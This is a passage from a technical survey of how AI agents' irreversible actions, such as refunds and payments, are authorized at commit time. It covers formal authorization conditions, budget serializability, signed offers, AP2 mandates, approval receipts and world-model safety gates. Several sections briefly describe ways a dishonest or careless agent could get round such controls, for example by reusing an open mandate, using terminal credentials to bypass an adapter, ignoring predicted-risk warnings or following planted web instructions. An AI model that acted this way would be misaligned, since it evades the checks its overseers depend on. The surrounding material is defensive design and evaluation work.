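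The coordinator can also run the checks before the vote. In the scheme with the fewest evaluations, the servers check permission only at commit, and a transaction with ten queries needs at most 19 evaluations under view consistency. In the strictest scheme, the servers re-evaluate all the earlier queries each time a new one arrives, for a total of 55 evaluations. Iskander and colleagues recommend the strictest scheme for long transactions during which the policy is likely to change, because it detects a lost permission before much work has to be rolled back.

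An agent that waits hours for approvals fits that description. But the protocol needs participants that can prepare, and most outside services can't. Like ordinary two-phase commit, it also can't account for a permission the manager withdraws after the vote.

### The definition of commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro moves the decisive check to the write. Under commit-time authorization, the executing service may apply an effect only if at least one complete, current justification covers that exact effect at the commit point. A justification is a set of claims, such as "the manager approved this refund" and "booking 310 is at version 7". Different services can supply the claims, and each service signs its own.

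The definition describes the situation as x = (σ, c), where σ is the true state of all the relevant records and c is the exact effect the agent has asked for. A justification J contains a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and an eligibility claim e. Without the subscripts for the policy and the state, the formula is:

> Valid(x, J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

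The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failed condition makes the justification invalid. The examples in the table come from the invented refund.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | The bundle has exactly one entry of each kind that the policy declares | Nobody has left out the booking's version |
| Trusted | Each claim is authentic and comes from an issuer that the policy trusts for that kind of claim | The agent can't vouch for the manager's approval |
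| Coherent | All the claims name the same justification | The version claim belongs to this approval, not to another one |
| Live | The grant is in force and covers the whole effect | The manager has not withdrawn her approval |
| Current | The premises match the present records | Booking 310 is still at version 7 |
| Ready | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The fraud check has finished |
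| Bound | The request is the effect that the justification covers | It is €180, for booking 310, to the original card |
| Eligible | Nobody has canceled or replaced this line of work | The agency has not stopped the task that produced the refund |

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't apply, but every policy must require a grant and a binding. An effect may also have several justifications, for instance because two managers each approved it. If 𝒞 is the set of them, the rule is:

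> CTA(x, 𝒞) ≡ ∃J ∈ 𝒞. Valid(x, J)

At least one justification in the set must be valid. If one manager withdraws her approval and the other doesn't, the refund can still go ahead. The service has to recheck the whole set when it writes the refund. If it rechecks only the approval that an earlier check selected, and that approval is the one withdrawn, it will refuse a refund that is still authorized.

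### Two approvals that do not add up to one

Coherence is the least obvious condition. Santos-Grueiro explains it with an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42. The owner gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and then revokes it, but leaves approval 3 in force.

| | Is the grant in force? | Does its version match the ticket? |
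|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes, it names version 8 |

Neither approval covers the change now, because approval 3 is for a different version of the ticket and the owner has withdrawn approval 4. Suppose a program checks separately for a grant in force and for a claim that names the current version. The first check finds approval 3, and the second finds the claim issued for approval 4. Both claims are authentic and true, so the program lets the agent change the ticket without a valid approval.

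Commit-time authorization requires a single justification that meets every condition. The separate checks show only that each condition is met by some justification, which may differ from one condition to the next, so it is a mistake to treat passing them as authorization. The coherence test enforces the requirement by having each issuer write the justification's identifier into the claim it signs. A bundle that mixes approval 3's grant with approval 4's version contains two identifiers, so the service rejects it.

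This strictness doesn't block valid changes as long as the service also receives the complete bundles. If the owner had left approval 4 in force, the mixed bundle would still fail, but approval 4's own bundle would pass and the service would make the change.

Systems can also avoid the problem by putting the version number inside the approval, which Santos-Grueiro allows as an alternative. Separate claims are useful when the approval service can't attest to every fact, for instance because another company keeps the ticket. Santos-Grueiro found the error only in constructed cases, so it isn't clear how often real systems combine approvals this way.

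The ticket example also formalizes the failure seen in the refund example, where a version guard fails to detect a withdrawn grant. Web services often use an If-Match condition as their version guard. If a newer decision replaces approval 3 while the ticket stays at version 7, the If-Match condition still holds, even though the justification's grant is no longer live.

### What the trace-safety theorem guarantees

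Santos-Grueiro's trace-safety theorem covers a service's behavior over any sequence of events in a model, not just at a single check. Between one write and the next, owners may revoke approvals, change records, cancel tasks or withdraw dependencies in any order. By the theorem, every effect in the service's log had a valid justification when the service applied it. If the policy requires a premise, some approval for the effect was also in force at that moment, and the approval's owner had given it for the target's then-current version.

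These conclusions depend on four assumptions:

- **The policy is complete.** It lists every fact that matters to authority, including, for a refund, whether the customer has already recovered her money through her card company.
- **There is no route around the executing service.** An administrator's script that writes directly to the payments table skips the check.
- **The check and the write are indivisible.** This is the requirement for any commit guard, applied here to the whole justification.
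- **Issuers are honest and careful.** Each one signs at most one claim of each kind per justification, never reuses an identifier, and names the version for which the owner actually gave the approval. If approvals 3 and 4 shared an identifier, the mixed bundle would pass. The theorem needs this assumption for its conclusion about the current version.

The model defines a write so that the service repeats the check in the same step, and it follows almost directly that every effect had a valid justification. The result about versions is more informative because it connects the formula to a separate record of which approvals the owners gave and when, and identifies what issuers must do for that connection to hold. The counterexamples are also useful because they show engineers how the guarantee fails when an assumption does not hold.

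Santos-Grueiro checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The collection has 139 theorems, of which 31 are statements from the paper, 20 are counterexamples and 88 are supporting results. Lean makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely. It can't establish that the model matches a working payment system, and the proofs leave out much of what such a system does:

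- They do not show that the Python services used in the tests behave like the model.
- They represent a signature as a mark that is either authentic or not, so they don't cover weaknesses in the cryptography.
- They omit crashes and recovery, and assume that the policy stays the same throughout.
- They compare version numbers, so they presume that a record never returns to a number it had before.

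The model's check also reads all the facts from one state, while in practice the approval and the booking may be in different companies' databases. A separate theorem covers a single-use reservation passed between two services, but the theorem allows a withdrawn approval to remain usable for a limited time. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that neither of the two prototypes with separate services satisfies the assumption about issuers as stated. In one of them, the claim contained the version the agent had observed, and the test was set up so that this version was the right one.

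None of these results concerns the accuracy of a dry run. The formula does not include the outcome that the dry run predicted, so every condition can hold even when the simulator has missed the bank's fee. The agency could add the dry run's result as a premise, which would show that the manager approved the refund based on that prediction, but not that the prediction was correct.

### Authority that runs out

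Commit-time authorization doesn't by itself use up an approval. In the refund example, the first payment changes the booking, so a second attempt under the same approval fails the version check. If the write doesn't change any version the approval depends on, the policy has to require a grant that the service can consume.

Checking each agent separately is not enough for a shared budget, because agents can together overspend it even when each has a valid approval and an unchanged account. Peng and Wu start from the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each ask to transfer 1. They define a correctness condition for such cases, called policy-state serializability, which applies to the whole history of decisions.

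The policy state is the set of facts that the rules consult, such as the total spent today. A history satisfies the condition if one can arrange its finished operations in a line, one after another, so that the line explains everything that happened. Every decision must be the one that the policy would give on the state just before that operation. An allowed operation changes the state at its place in the line, and a denied one changes nothing. The line must lead to the same effects and the same final state as the real history. It must also respect real time, so that an operation that finished before another began comes first. For operation i, with request reqᵢ and policy state Sᵢ, the rule is:

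> dᵢ = Pᵢ(reqᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ))
>
> Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow", and Sᵢ if dᵢ is "deny"

Here Q reads the relevant facts from the state, P is the policy, d is its decision and E is the effect. Suppose the system allowed both transfers. If agent A's transfer comes first, the policy evaluates 9 + 1 = 10 and allows it. For agent B's transfer, the policy then evaluates 10 + 1 = 11 and denies it, but the real system allowed it. Putting B first produces the same contradiction for A. Neither order matches the history, so the history violates the condition. A system that allows one transfer and denies the other satisfies it.

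The operations don't have to run one at a time. Peng and Wu give each governed fact a name, called a scope, such as "team-budget:research". The component that owns the budget declares which scopes a policy reads and which ones an effect reads or changes. The runtime takes control of all the scopes involved before deciding on a transfer and keeps it until the write is complete. Two transfers from the same team must therefore run one after the other, even if they draw on different accounts, while another team's transfers continue.

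The proof orders the operations by when each effect commits or the runtime records a denial. By assumption, any other effect that could have changed a fact behind a decision shares a scope with that decision, so it can't take place unnoticed between the decision and the write. Each decision is therefore the one the policy would have given at that point in the order.

The guarantee depends on correctly declared scopes. If the component's programmer forgets to declare that a transfer changes the team's budget, the runtime does not protect the budget and the guarantee no longer applies. Database writes that bypass the runtime cause the same problem, as in Santos-Grueiro's model.

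### Tests on shared budgets

Peng and Wu tested their prototype, MasuGate, on a PostgreSQL database with scripted requests and no language model. In one workload, 256 operations competed for a budget that had room for 50. MasuGate allowed exactly 50 in each of five runs. A program that checked the budget and then wrote in a separate step allowed 79.4 on average. Cedar, an existing policy engine, allowed 80.8 when the caller read the spending total and passed it along with the request. Cedar's decisions were correct for the totals it received, but connecting it to the database this way let those totals go out of date before the write.

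A single lock on the whole system also allowed exactly 50, as did a database transaction with the budget rule written into its code. When each operation had to spend 10 milliseconds inside the protected step, MasuGate completed 86.4 operations per second and the single lock completed 52.7. Without that delay, the single lock was slightly faster. The hand-written transaction was about as fast as MasuGate, but changing its rules required more edits to trusted code. For five rule changes, Peng and Wu had to edit 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version, compared with 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy text in MasuGate.

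Human approval is harder to handle. Policy-state serializability covers only finished decisions, so a system can satisfy it and still discard every approval that a manager gives. Peng and Wu measured this with up to 64 teams. One transfer in ten waited one second for approval while other agents tried to spend the same budget. The table compares five ways of handling the wait, with progress figures for 64 teams.

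| While an approval is pending, the system | Approvals that became invalid | Unrelated transfers finished within the second |
|---|---|---|
| Locks everything | 0% | 0% |
| Releases the single lock and checks again afterward | 100% | 13.9% |
| Releases the affected scopes and checks again afterward | 100% | 18.0% |
| Holds the affected scopes, so competitors wait | 0% | 7.5% |
| Reserves the amount, so it can refuse competitors at once | 0% | 12.4% |

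The 100% figures come from a workload in which a competitor always spent the budget first, so they don't measure how often a real company would lose an approval. They do show that checking again at the commit point protects the budget, but the system then refuses a purchase the manager has approved because someone else has used the money. Holding or reserving the budget keeps her approval usable, but in this prototype it slowed unrelated work when many teams were active.

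The last test imitated a purchasing department with limits on daily cost, team budgets and stock. On average, both versions of MasuGate completed 70.6 of the 256 scripted workflows, all of them valid. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6, of which 59.0 were valid. Omnigent, another system for governing agents, completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid. The Microsoft toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its cost guard checks and charges in one step. Its errors involved team budgets and stock, where the decision came before the database write. Peng and Wu chose how to connect the other two systems to the database, and a different integration might have produced better results.

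All the protected effects in these tests were writes to a database that MasuGate controlled. An outside payment company can't join a transaction in that database. For such cases, Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget, recording the intended payment under a fixed identifier, and then calling the company. Once the outcome is known, the system would use up the reservation or release it. If the outcome remained unclear, it would set the money aside. Peng and Wu leave designing and testing this procedure to future work.

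## Designs for signed offers, bound approvals and reservations

An outside payment company can make a binding promise before any money moves, even though it can't join a transaction in the travel agency's database. In the refund example, the dry run predicted a cost of €180 because the simulator left out the bank's €25 fee. The agency could instead ask the bank for a signed offer to send €180 to the customer for a total of €205 if the request arrives by 12:05. The manager would then know the full cost before approving the refund.

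To turn a forecast into a commitment, a service has to fix its terms in a form it can't later deny and reserve whatever it needs to honor them. Signing an offer doesn't reserve anything, so a hotel can sign an offer for its last room and sell the room to someone else a minute later.

### What a signed offer contains

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes how agents could buy refundable goods and services with stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) uses the example of an airline that needs hotel rooms for stranded passengers. Together, the two papers' offer formats cover six kinds of information.

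| Field | What it fixes | The bank's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who makes the offer and who may accept it | The bank and the travel agency |
| Exact effect | The operation, its target and the quantity | Send €180 to the card that paid for booking 310 |
| Price and conditional charges | The amount, the currency and any charge the service may add | A €25 fee, for a total of €205 |
| Version | Which revision of the terms this is | Revision 1 |
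| Expiry | The last moment to accept | 12:05 |
| Identifier | Which offer a later message refers to | A digest of the other fields |

Mohammadkhani and colleagues compute each offer's identifier from the whole offer, including its deadlines. The buyer's agent includes this identifier in the authorization it signs. If anyone changes the price or a deadline afterward, the offer has a different identifier, and the program that holds the buyer's money rejects the mismatch.

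Conditional charges need a limit. Eberhardt and Habiba calculate a maximum exposure for each offer, which is the most the buyer could end up owing. If the bank's offer read "€25, plus any charges by the receiving bank", it would have no maximum, and under their rules the agency's agent could not accept it on its own.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these fields and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the signer was entitled to bind the bank, that the bank has the money, that the offer lists every charge, or that the manager wants the refund.

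Some fields only refer to other documents. For example, an offer in the Agentic Settlement Protocol points to the seller's refund rules. If the seller can edit those rules, the terms can change while the signature stays valid. Adding a digest of the rules to the offer would prevent this.

### Who signs for the seller

The Agentic Settlement Protocol has three signing models, and each offer has a field that records which one applies:

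- Direct: the seller signs each offer with its own key. This suits a business that issues few quotes.
- Delegated: the seller registers a key that belongs to a connector, the software that links its booking system to the protocol. The seller limits which kinds of goods the connector may offer, up to what amount and for how long. This suits a platform with thousands of sellers, who can't each sign every machine-generated quote.
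- Operator-signed under mandate: the seller signs a standing permission. The operator, which is the company that runs the protocol, then signs offers with its own key and includes a reference to that permission.

In the delegated and mandate models, whoever holds the key can commit the seller to prices it has never seen, within limits the seller set. A buyer therefore has to check the signer's authority in the operator's registry as well as the signature. The seller can revoke a delegation at any time, which invalidates offers the connector signs afterward. Offers signed before the revocation presumably stand until they expire.

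A limit on each offer doesn't limit the total, so the operator, which has to pay refunds that a seller can't cover, also sets a ceiling on what it could owe for each seller. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a seller at $90,000 of a $100,000 ceiling. If the operator checked the ceiling separately for each of a hundred simultaneous $1,000 offers, all of them could pass, and the total could reach $190,000. The protocol therefore deducts each offer from the seller's remaining allowance in the same indivisible step that approves it, and restores the amount if the offer expires.

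### Holding the goods before making the offer

The Agentic Settlement Protocol backs an offer by reserving the goods first. For a hotel room, the sequence is:

1. The buyer's agent asks for a price. The connector asks the hotel's booking system for a provisional hold, and the system returns the time at which the hold expires.
2. The connector works out the payment deadlines from that time, and the authorized signer issues the offer.
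3. The buyer's agent signs an authorization for that offer. An escrow, a program on a blockchain that holds money under fixed rules, takes the payment but doesn't yet pass it to the hotel.
4. The connector tells the booking system to confirm the room.
5. The operator sends the escrow a signed record of the confirmation, and the escrow pays the hotel. If the hotel can't confirm, the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after the escrow's deadline.

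The booking system and the escrow have separate clocks, so nobody can make the two holds expire at the same instant. The protocol adds an earlier deadline, after which the connector stops confirming rooms:

> t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

Here t_issue is the deadline for confirming the room, t_h is when the buyer can reclaim the money, and t_e is when the hotel's hold ends. δ is the allowance for clock differences. M is the time the operator needs to get a payment safely onto the blockchain, including δ. The proposed settings keep M under five minutes.

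Suppose the hotel holds the room until 18:00:00, δ is 30 seconds and M is five minutes. The escrow must release the money by 17:59:30, so the connector has to stop confirming before 17:54:30. The hotel loses a few minutes in which it could have sold the room, but it avoids confirming a room just as the buyer takes the money back.

This works only if the operator is as fast as M assumes. If its computers fail after the hotel confirms the room, the payment may reach the escrow too late, and the buyer can then reclaim the money. Under the protocol, the operator must then pay the hotel, because the operator chose M.

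The escrow also relies on the connector's honesty. For most travel and physical goods, the record that releases the payment shows only that the connector reported a confirmation number at a certain time. A buyer who suspects a false record can compare it with the hotel's record and challenge the payment, typically within 24 hours. Mohammadkhani and colleagues support their safety claims with informal arguments and have not yet published measurements.

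### Offer, accept, confirm

Eberhardt and Habiba's design reserves the buyer's money before the seller's rooms. The selling hotel makes an offer, the buying airline accepts it, and the hotel confirms. Each company runs a gateway, a program that checks authority and controls the company's resources, so that its agent can't commit the company directly.

Before the airline's acceptance goes out, its gateway reserves the maximum exposure of the offer. It may do so only if the following holds:

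> C + Σ E(r) + E(o) ≤ B

B is the airline's budget, C is what it has already committed, Σ E(r) is the total of its outstanding reservations, and E(o) is the maximum exposure of the new offer. The airline's gateway makes this check, records the reservation and queues the acceptance for sending in one transaction. The hotel's gateway then verifies the acceptance, checks its own authority and inventory, and records a final decision either to confirm and allocate the rooms or to close the offer, which rules out a later confirmation.

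The hotel therefore doesn't promise to keep rooms free when it makes an offer. Another customer may take them before the airline accepts, and the hotel will then close the offer. The airline has a commitment only once it receives the confirmation.

A revised offer is a new record that needs a new check. Suppose the hotel offers 40 rooms at €120 with free cancellation, and the airline's compliance program approves the terms. The hotel then lowers the price to €110 but removes free cancellation. The airline may have a rule against non-refundable bookings, and the earlier approval didn't cover the change. In this design, the compliance result and the acceptance each contain a digest of the exact offer they refer to, so the old result can't authorize the new terms.

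A revision also doesn't cancel an acceptance that is already on its way. If the airline accepts the €120 offer and then the €110 offer, it has to reserve both €4,800 and €4,400 until the hotel closes one of them. With a budget of €10,000, it can't accept another hotel's €1,000 offer in the meantime, even though it wants only one of the two blocks.

The airline must keep its reservation even after the hotel's deadline has passed, because the hotel may have confirmed in time and the message may still be in transit. The airline releases the money only when it verifies that the hotel closed the offer. Like a database that has voted yes in two-phase commit, it may have to wait for as long as the hotel is unreachable. The Agentic Settlement Protocol avoids this wait by letting the buyer reclaim the money at a fixed time, but someone then has to bear the loss from a late payment.

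Eberhardt and Habiba prove that the airline stays within its budget, that the hotel never both confirms and closes the same revision, and that the airline always has money set aside for a confirmed booking. The proofs assume that the gateways are honest, that their records survive crashes, and that every program using the money or rooms follows the same rules. The researchers have built the messaging layer, which runs in a test environment with one operator. The gateways exist only as a specification, checked on small models.

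### The merchant-signed checkout in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, and released a new version, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026). The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so it requires deterministic code, not a language model, to make the checks a payment depends on.

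When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes this signature as a signal that the merchant will fulfill the cart.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the user the checkout and the payment method.
3. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
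4. The credential provider, which supplies the user's card or other means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed and with the current state of the cart. If they match, it starts the payment.

The hash ties the payment to one checkout, so the agent can't get approval for one cart and pay for another. The related Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) puts the merchant's entire signed response inside the Checkout Mandate, and the buyer's side signs that response too. Earlier versions of AP2 used a "CartMandate" for the merchant's offer. The equivalent checkout in AP2's guide to UCP lists the items and the total price, including tax and shipping, so it would cover the kind of charge that the refund simulator missed.

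If the user is absent, the agent needs permission before there is a cart to approve. AP2 therefore gives each mandate an open and a closed form.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The user's conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find | Authorization of one finished checkout |
| Payment Mandate | Limits on the payment, such as a budget or a list of allowed cards | Authorization to pay one amount for that checkout |

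The user signs the open mandates, which contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. The agent later signs the closed ones. The merchant receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates and checks whether the finished checkout meets the user's conditions. The credential provider does the same for the payment. If it's unclear whether a condition is met, either can ask the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

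An open mandate could fit several carts, so AP2 forbids the agent to present another cart until it has received a rejection for the last one. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases under one permission. But it relies on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a possible attacker. A credential provider that wants protection from a dishonest agent would have to keep its own record of the mandates that agents have used.

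De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, object that agent payment protocols create strong evidence for the facts they sign but don't show that the signed cart matches what the user asked for. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the price, but someone has to decide which seats count as near. If the agent lists the wrong sections and the user approves the list without noticing, every later signature will be valid even though the seats aren't near the stage.

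AP2 reduces this risk by making the agent state its understanding of the task to the user before the user leaves. Showing the user the final cart is a stronger check, but it depends on the user reading the cart closely, and the user loses the convenience of an agent that shops alone.

The agent may also lack the facts to judge a purchase. In a pilot by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, an agent reached a resort's price page and found a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge, but nothing about tax, so it couldn't tell whether the stay fit the budget. Among 330 merchants with online stores, automated rules could determine the full total at only 18. The researchers have not validated their benchmark, and their programs identified themselves as automated, which leads some sites to block them. A signed checkout with a full price breakdown would solve this problem at merchants that adopt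 one.

### Tying an approval to its evidence

A signed offer fixes what the service will do. The approval also needs to be fixed, because a log entry such as "the manager approved this" doesn't record which version of the refund she saw or what she knew about it. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (*Guarded Commits*, 2026) store each approval as a record that a program can test before an irreversible action. The record contains a fixed copy of the evidence shown to the reviewer, the version of the approval policy and a hash of the item the reviewer approved.

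An adapter, the program that calls the outside service, executes the action only if four conditions hold:

- The workflow took a permitted path to the action, and that path included the required approval.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version and the set of earlier records that the system fixed at the start.
- The item that the adapter is about to use matches the hash in the approval.
- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it met the extra conditions for doing so.

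The hash also covers corrections. If the manager changes a refund from €180 to €150, the record contains hashes of the original request, her change and the result. The adapter executes only the €150 version.

To avoid asking a reviewer the same question twice, the system can reuse an earlier answer, but only if the policy version is the same, the new case exactly matches the old one after the system standardizes their format, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary credentials. The system then writes a new approval record for the new action.

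The scheme fails if the agent can reach the outside service by another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require that only the adapter hold the password or key for the action. They point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in a terminal where the user's own credentials are available. An agent there could merge code without going through the adapter.

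The checks also depend on state that the system fixed earlier. None of the four conditions tests whether the manager has since withdrawn her approval. If a clerk refunds €60 while the €180 request stays the same, the request still matches its hash. The payment service would need its own commit guard to catch either change.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing approvals from 271,035 traces of past code review, translation and writing assistance. The artifact hashes matched wherever the original data included them. On synthetic workflows, their validator accepted correct plans and rejected those with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval or an uncovered path. These results show that one can build the records from realistic data. The tests included no live actions, so they don't show whether the records would prevent mistakes in a working approval system.

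A faithful record is of little use if the approval screen showed something else. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) uses the term "consent integrity" for the requirement that the screen match the action. According to Santos-Grueiro, the design binds the approval dialog to the exact action, so a dialog for a €180 refund can't lead to a €1,800 one. In his comparison of related designs, he finds no stated requirement that the approval still be in force at execution, so a separate check would have to catch the manager's withdrawal. He makes the comparison to support his own design, which has such a requirement.

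### Receipts that others can check offline

The agency's bank or an auditor may want proof of an approval without trusting the agency's database. Schrock (2026) proposes a format for such proof in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which is a working document submitted under its author's name rather than produced by a standards working group. The current version expires on 17 February 2027.

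In the draft's example, an agent proposes a wire transfer of $2.4 million that needs two approvers. Each approver signs a statement with a key that the operator of the approval system doesn't have. The statement includes:

- a hash of the exact transfer
- the policy and a hash of its exact version
- the agent that proposed the transfer and the service that is meant to execute it
- a random number that is unique to this approver's signature
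- a second random number that all approvers share for this attempt
- the time of issue and an expiry time, 15 minutes later in the example

The shared number prevents someone from combining approvals from different attempts. Suppose one approver signs in the morning, the attempt lapses, and the other signs a new request for the same transfer in the afternoon. Both signatures are genuine, but they don't count as two approvals because they belong to different attempts. Santos-Grueiro guards against the same kind of error by requiring all the claims behind an effect to belong to one justification.

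The format can also include a digest of what the approval software displayed. Schrock notes that even trusted evidence of this kind does not prove that the approver understood the transfer or that the screen showed those words.

An auditor can use a receipt offline to confirm who signed what, but according to the draft, this does not establish current revocation status. A copy of the receipt made at 17:22 does not change if the company withdraws an approver's authority at 17:25. The copy also can't show whether another service has already used the approval. The executing service needs an online record that it checks and updates in one step to prevent a second use. Schrock therefore calls the receipt evidence, not authorization, and leaves the decision to the service that controls access.

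### Reserving permission for one action

When one service stores approvals and another stores the records, the executing service must get current permission without locking the approval service. Santos-Grueiro does this with a reservation, a signed, single-use permission for one exact refund that the approval service issues after checking the manager's approval. The reservation contains the approval it came from, the policy version, the exact effect, the booking version, an expiry time and a random number (a nonce).

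The payment service verifies the reservation, records the nonce and issues the refund in one indivisible step. A second attempt with the same nonce fails, even if the booking has returned to its old version number. A request for a different amount fails because it doesn't match the effect recorded in the reservation, and a request made after the booking has changed fails the version check.

A theorem, which Santos-Grueiro checked in Lean, limits how old a reservation can be when the service uses it. Let τ be its lifetime, and let each service's clock be within ε of a common time. The service then uses the reservation no later than

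> τ + 2ε

after issue. The approval service's clock may be fast by ε, which sets the expiry time up to ε too late. The payment service's clock may be slow by ε, so it may accept the reservation for another ε after that. With a lifetime of 1 second and a clock error of 1 millisecond, the limit is 1 + 0.002 = 1.002 seconds.

During that time, the reservation can stay valid after the approval behind it ends. Suppose the manager withdraws her approval 10 milliseconds after the approval service issues the reservation. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry, the nonce and the booking, but it doesn't query the approval service again, so it may still make the refund up to 0.992 seconds after her withdrawal. The same applies if the agency cancels the agent's task, because the approval service checks the task's status only when it issues the reservation.

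A withdrawal can take effect immediately only if the payment service checks for it before every write or the approval service takes part in the commit. Either choice makes each refund depend on both services being available. With a short reservation, the withdrawal can instead take effect after a limited delay. The reservation shouldn't replace the manager's approval, which may have to last for hours. The agent can wait for her decision and request the reservation only when it is ready to send the refund.

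Santos-Grueiro measured the delay with two services that each kept a small database. The complete path, from checking the evidence to using the reservation, took a median of about 47 to 48 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 53 to 54 on one cloud machine and 56 to 57 on two. That is a small delay for a refund that has already waited for a person. The cloud machines were in the same zone, so these figures don't cover services in distant data centers.

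A reservation's lifetime has to allow for delays in the agent's own software. With 16 workers in one desktop program, almost no reservation with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds reached the payment service in time, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to send it. When each worker ran as a separate process on the cloud machines and changed a different record, about 96% succeeded within the same limit. With a lifetime of 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69% did.

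The result was very different when workers competed for one record. When 16 workers sent requests for it at once, only 6.25% of the requests (one in 16) completed. All 16 could hold a reservation for version 7 of the record, but the first write to arrive moved it to version 8, and the other 15 requests then failed the version check. With four workers, 25% completed. In the repeated cloud tests, exactly one request in every burst of 16 completed, and there were no unauthorized writes.

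The figure is low because the reservation grants permission to attempt one exact change but doesn't keep the record free for that change. A hotel's hold on a room or Peng and Wu's reservation of part of a budget keeps competitors from taking the resource before the holder uses it. Making the reservation last longer doesn't help the 15 losing workers, because their permission refers to a version of the record that no longer exists. It only extends the time during which a withdrawn approval can still take effect.

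## Experiments in which a model predicts the outcome

A signed offer or a reservation fixes the effect that a service will execute, but the agent and its manager still need to know what that effect will lead to. The easiest way to predict this is to give a model the current state and the proposed action and ask it what would follow. This changes no records and requires neither the bank's cooperation nor a copy of the booking system. Researchers call a model used this way a world model. It can be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions, or a smaller model trained on records of past actions and their results.

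ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate an agent's tools so that researchers could find risky behavior without running the real tools. WebDreamer (2024) used a language model to simulate candidate actions on a website before the agent chose one. Later experiments found that such predictions can reduce rule violations. However, the predictions miss many harmful actions, and agents often ignore or misuse them.

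### Advice and gates

A prediction can serve as advice or as a gate. Suppose the model predicts that the agent's €180 refund would bring total refunds on booking 310 to €240, over the €200 limit. If the prediction is advice, the agent reads it and may still send the refund. With a gate, a program withholds the request when the predicted risk is too high, so the agent has to propose something else. This stops the agent from ignoring correct warnings, but it also blocks a refund whenever a warning is false. In both cases, a prediction of "no risk" does not authorize the refund.

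In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They were concerned with delayed harm. For example, they observed that an agent setting up a software project might change the computer's main Python version to get the code running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but it breaks other services that depend on the old version.

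SafePred's world model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, the latest steps and the agent's plan. It describes the immediate change on the screen and, separately, the likely effect on the rest of the task. It then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets the explanation and has to revise its action and its plan.

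With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the rules from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a test of computer use. On WASP, in which attackers plant instructions on websites, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both tests. But a language model judged compliance, and the evidence on delayed harm is limited. On the tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term risks, the reported percentages correspond to 41 compliant tasks out of 44 without SafePred and all 44 with it.

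### A comparison of no prediction, advice and a gate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared the two uses directly. They ran each agent in three settings:

- No prediction: the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- Advice: the agent can consult a world model about an action, and it decides whether to do so and what to do with the answer.
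- Gate: a program has the world model check each eligible action and sends blocked ones back for revision. The program then checks the revised action as well.

The usual restrictions of the test environment, such as tool permissions, applied in all three settings. By default, the same language model acted as both agent and world model.

One of the two environments, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows such as filing a compliance report. Its safety adherence score falls when an agent crosses a boundary on tools, resources or the flow of information. A separate completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

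| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

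The gate raised safety adherence for all four agents. Qwen3.5-27B gained more than eight points with little loss in completion, while GLM-5.3-Flash gained ten points but lost more than eight points in completion. Advice had no consistent effect on safety.

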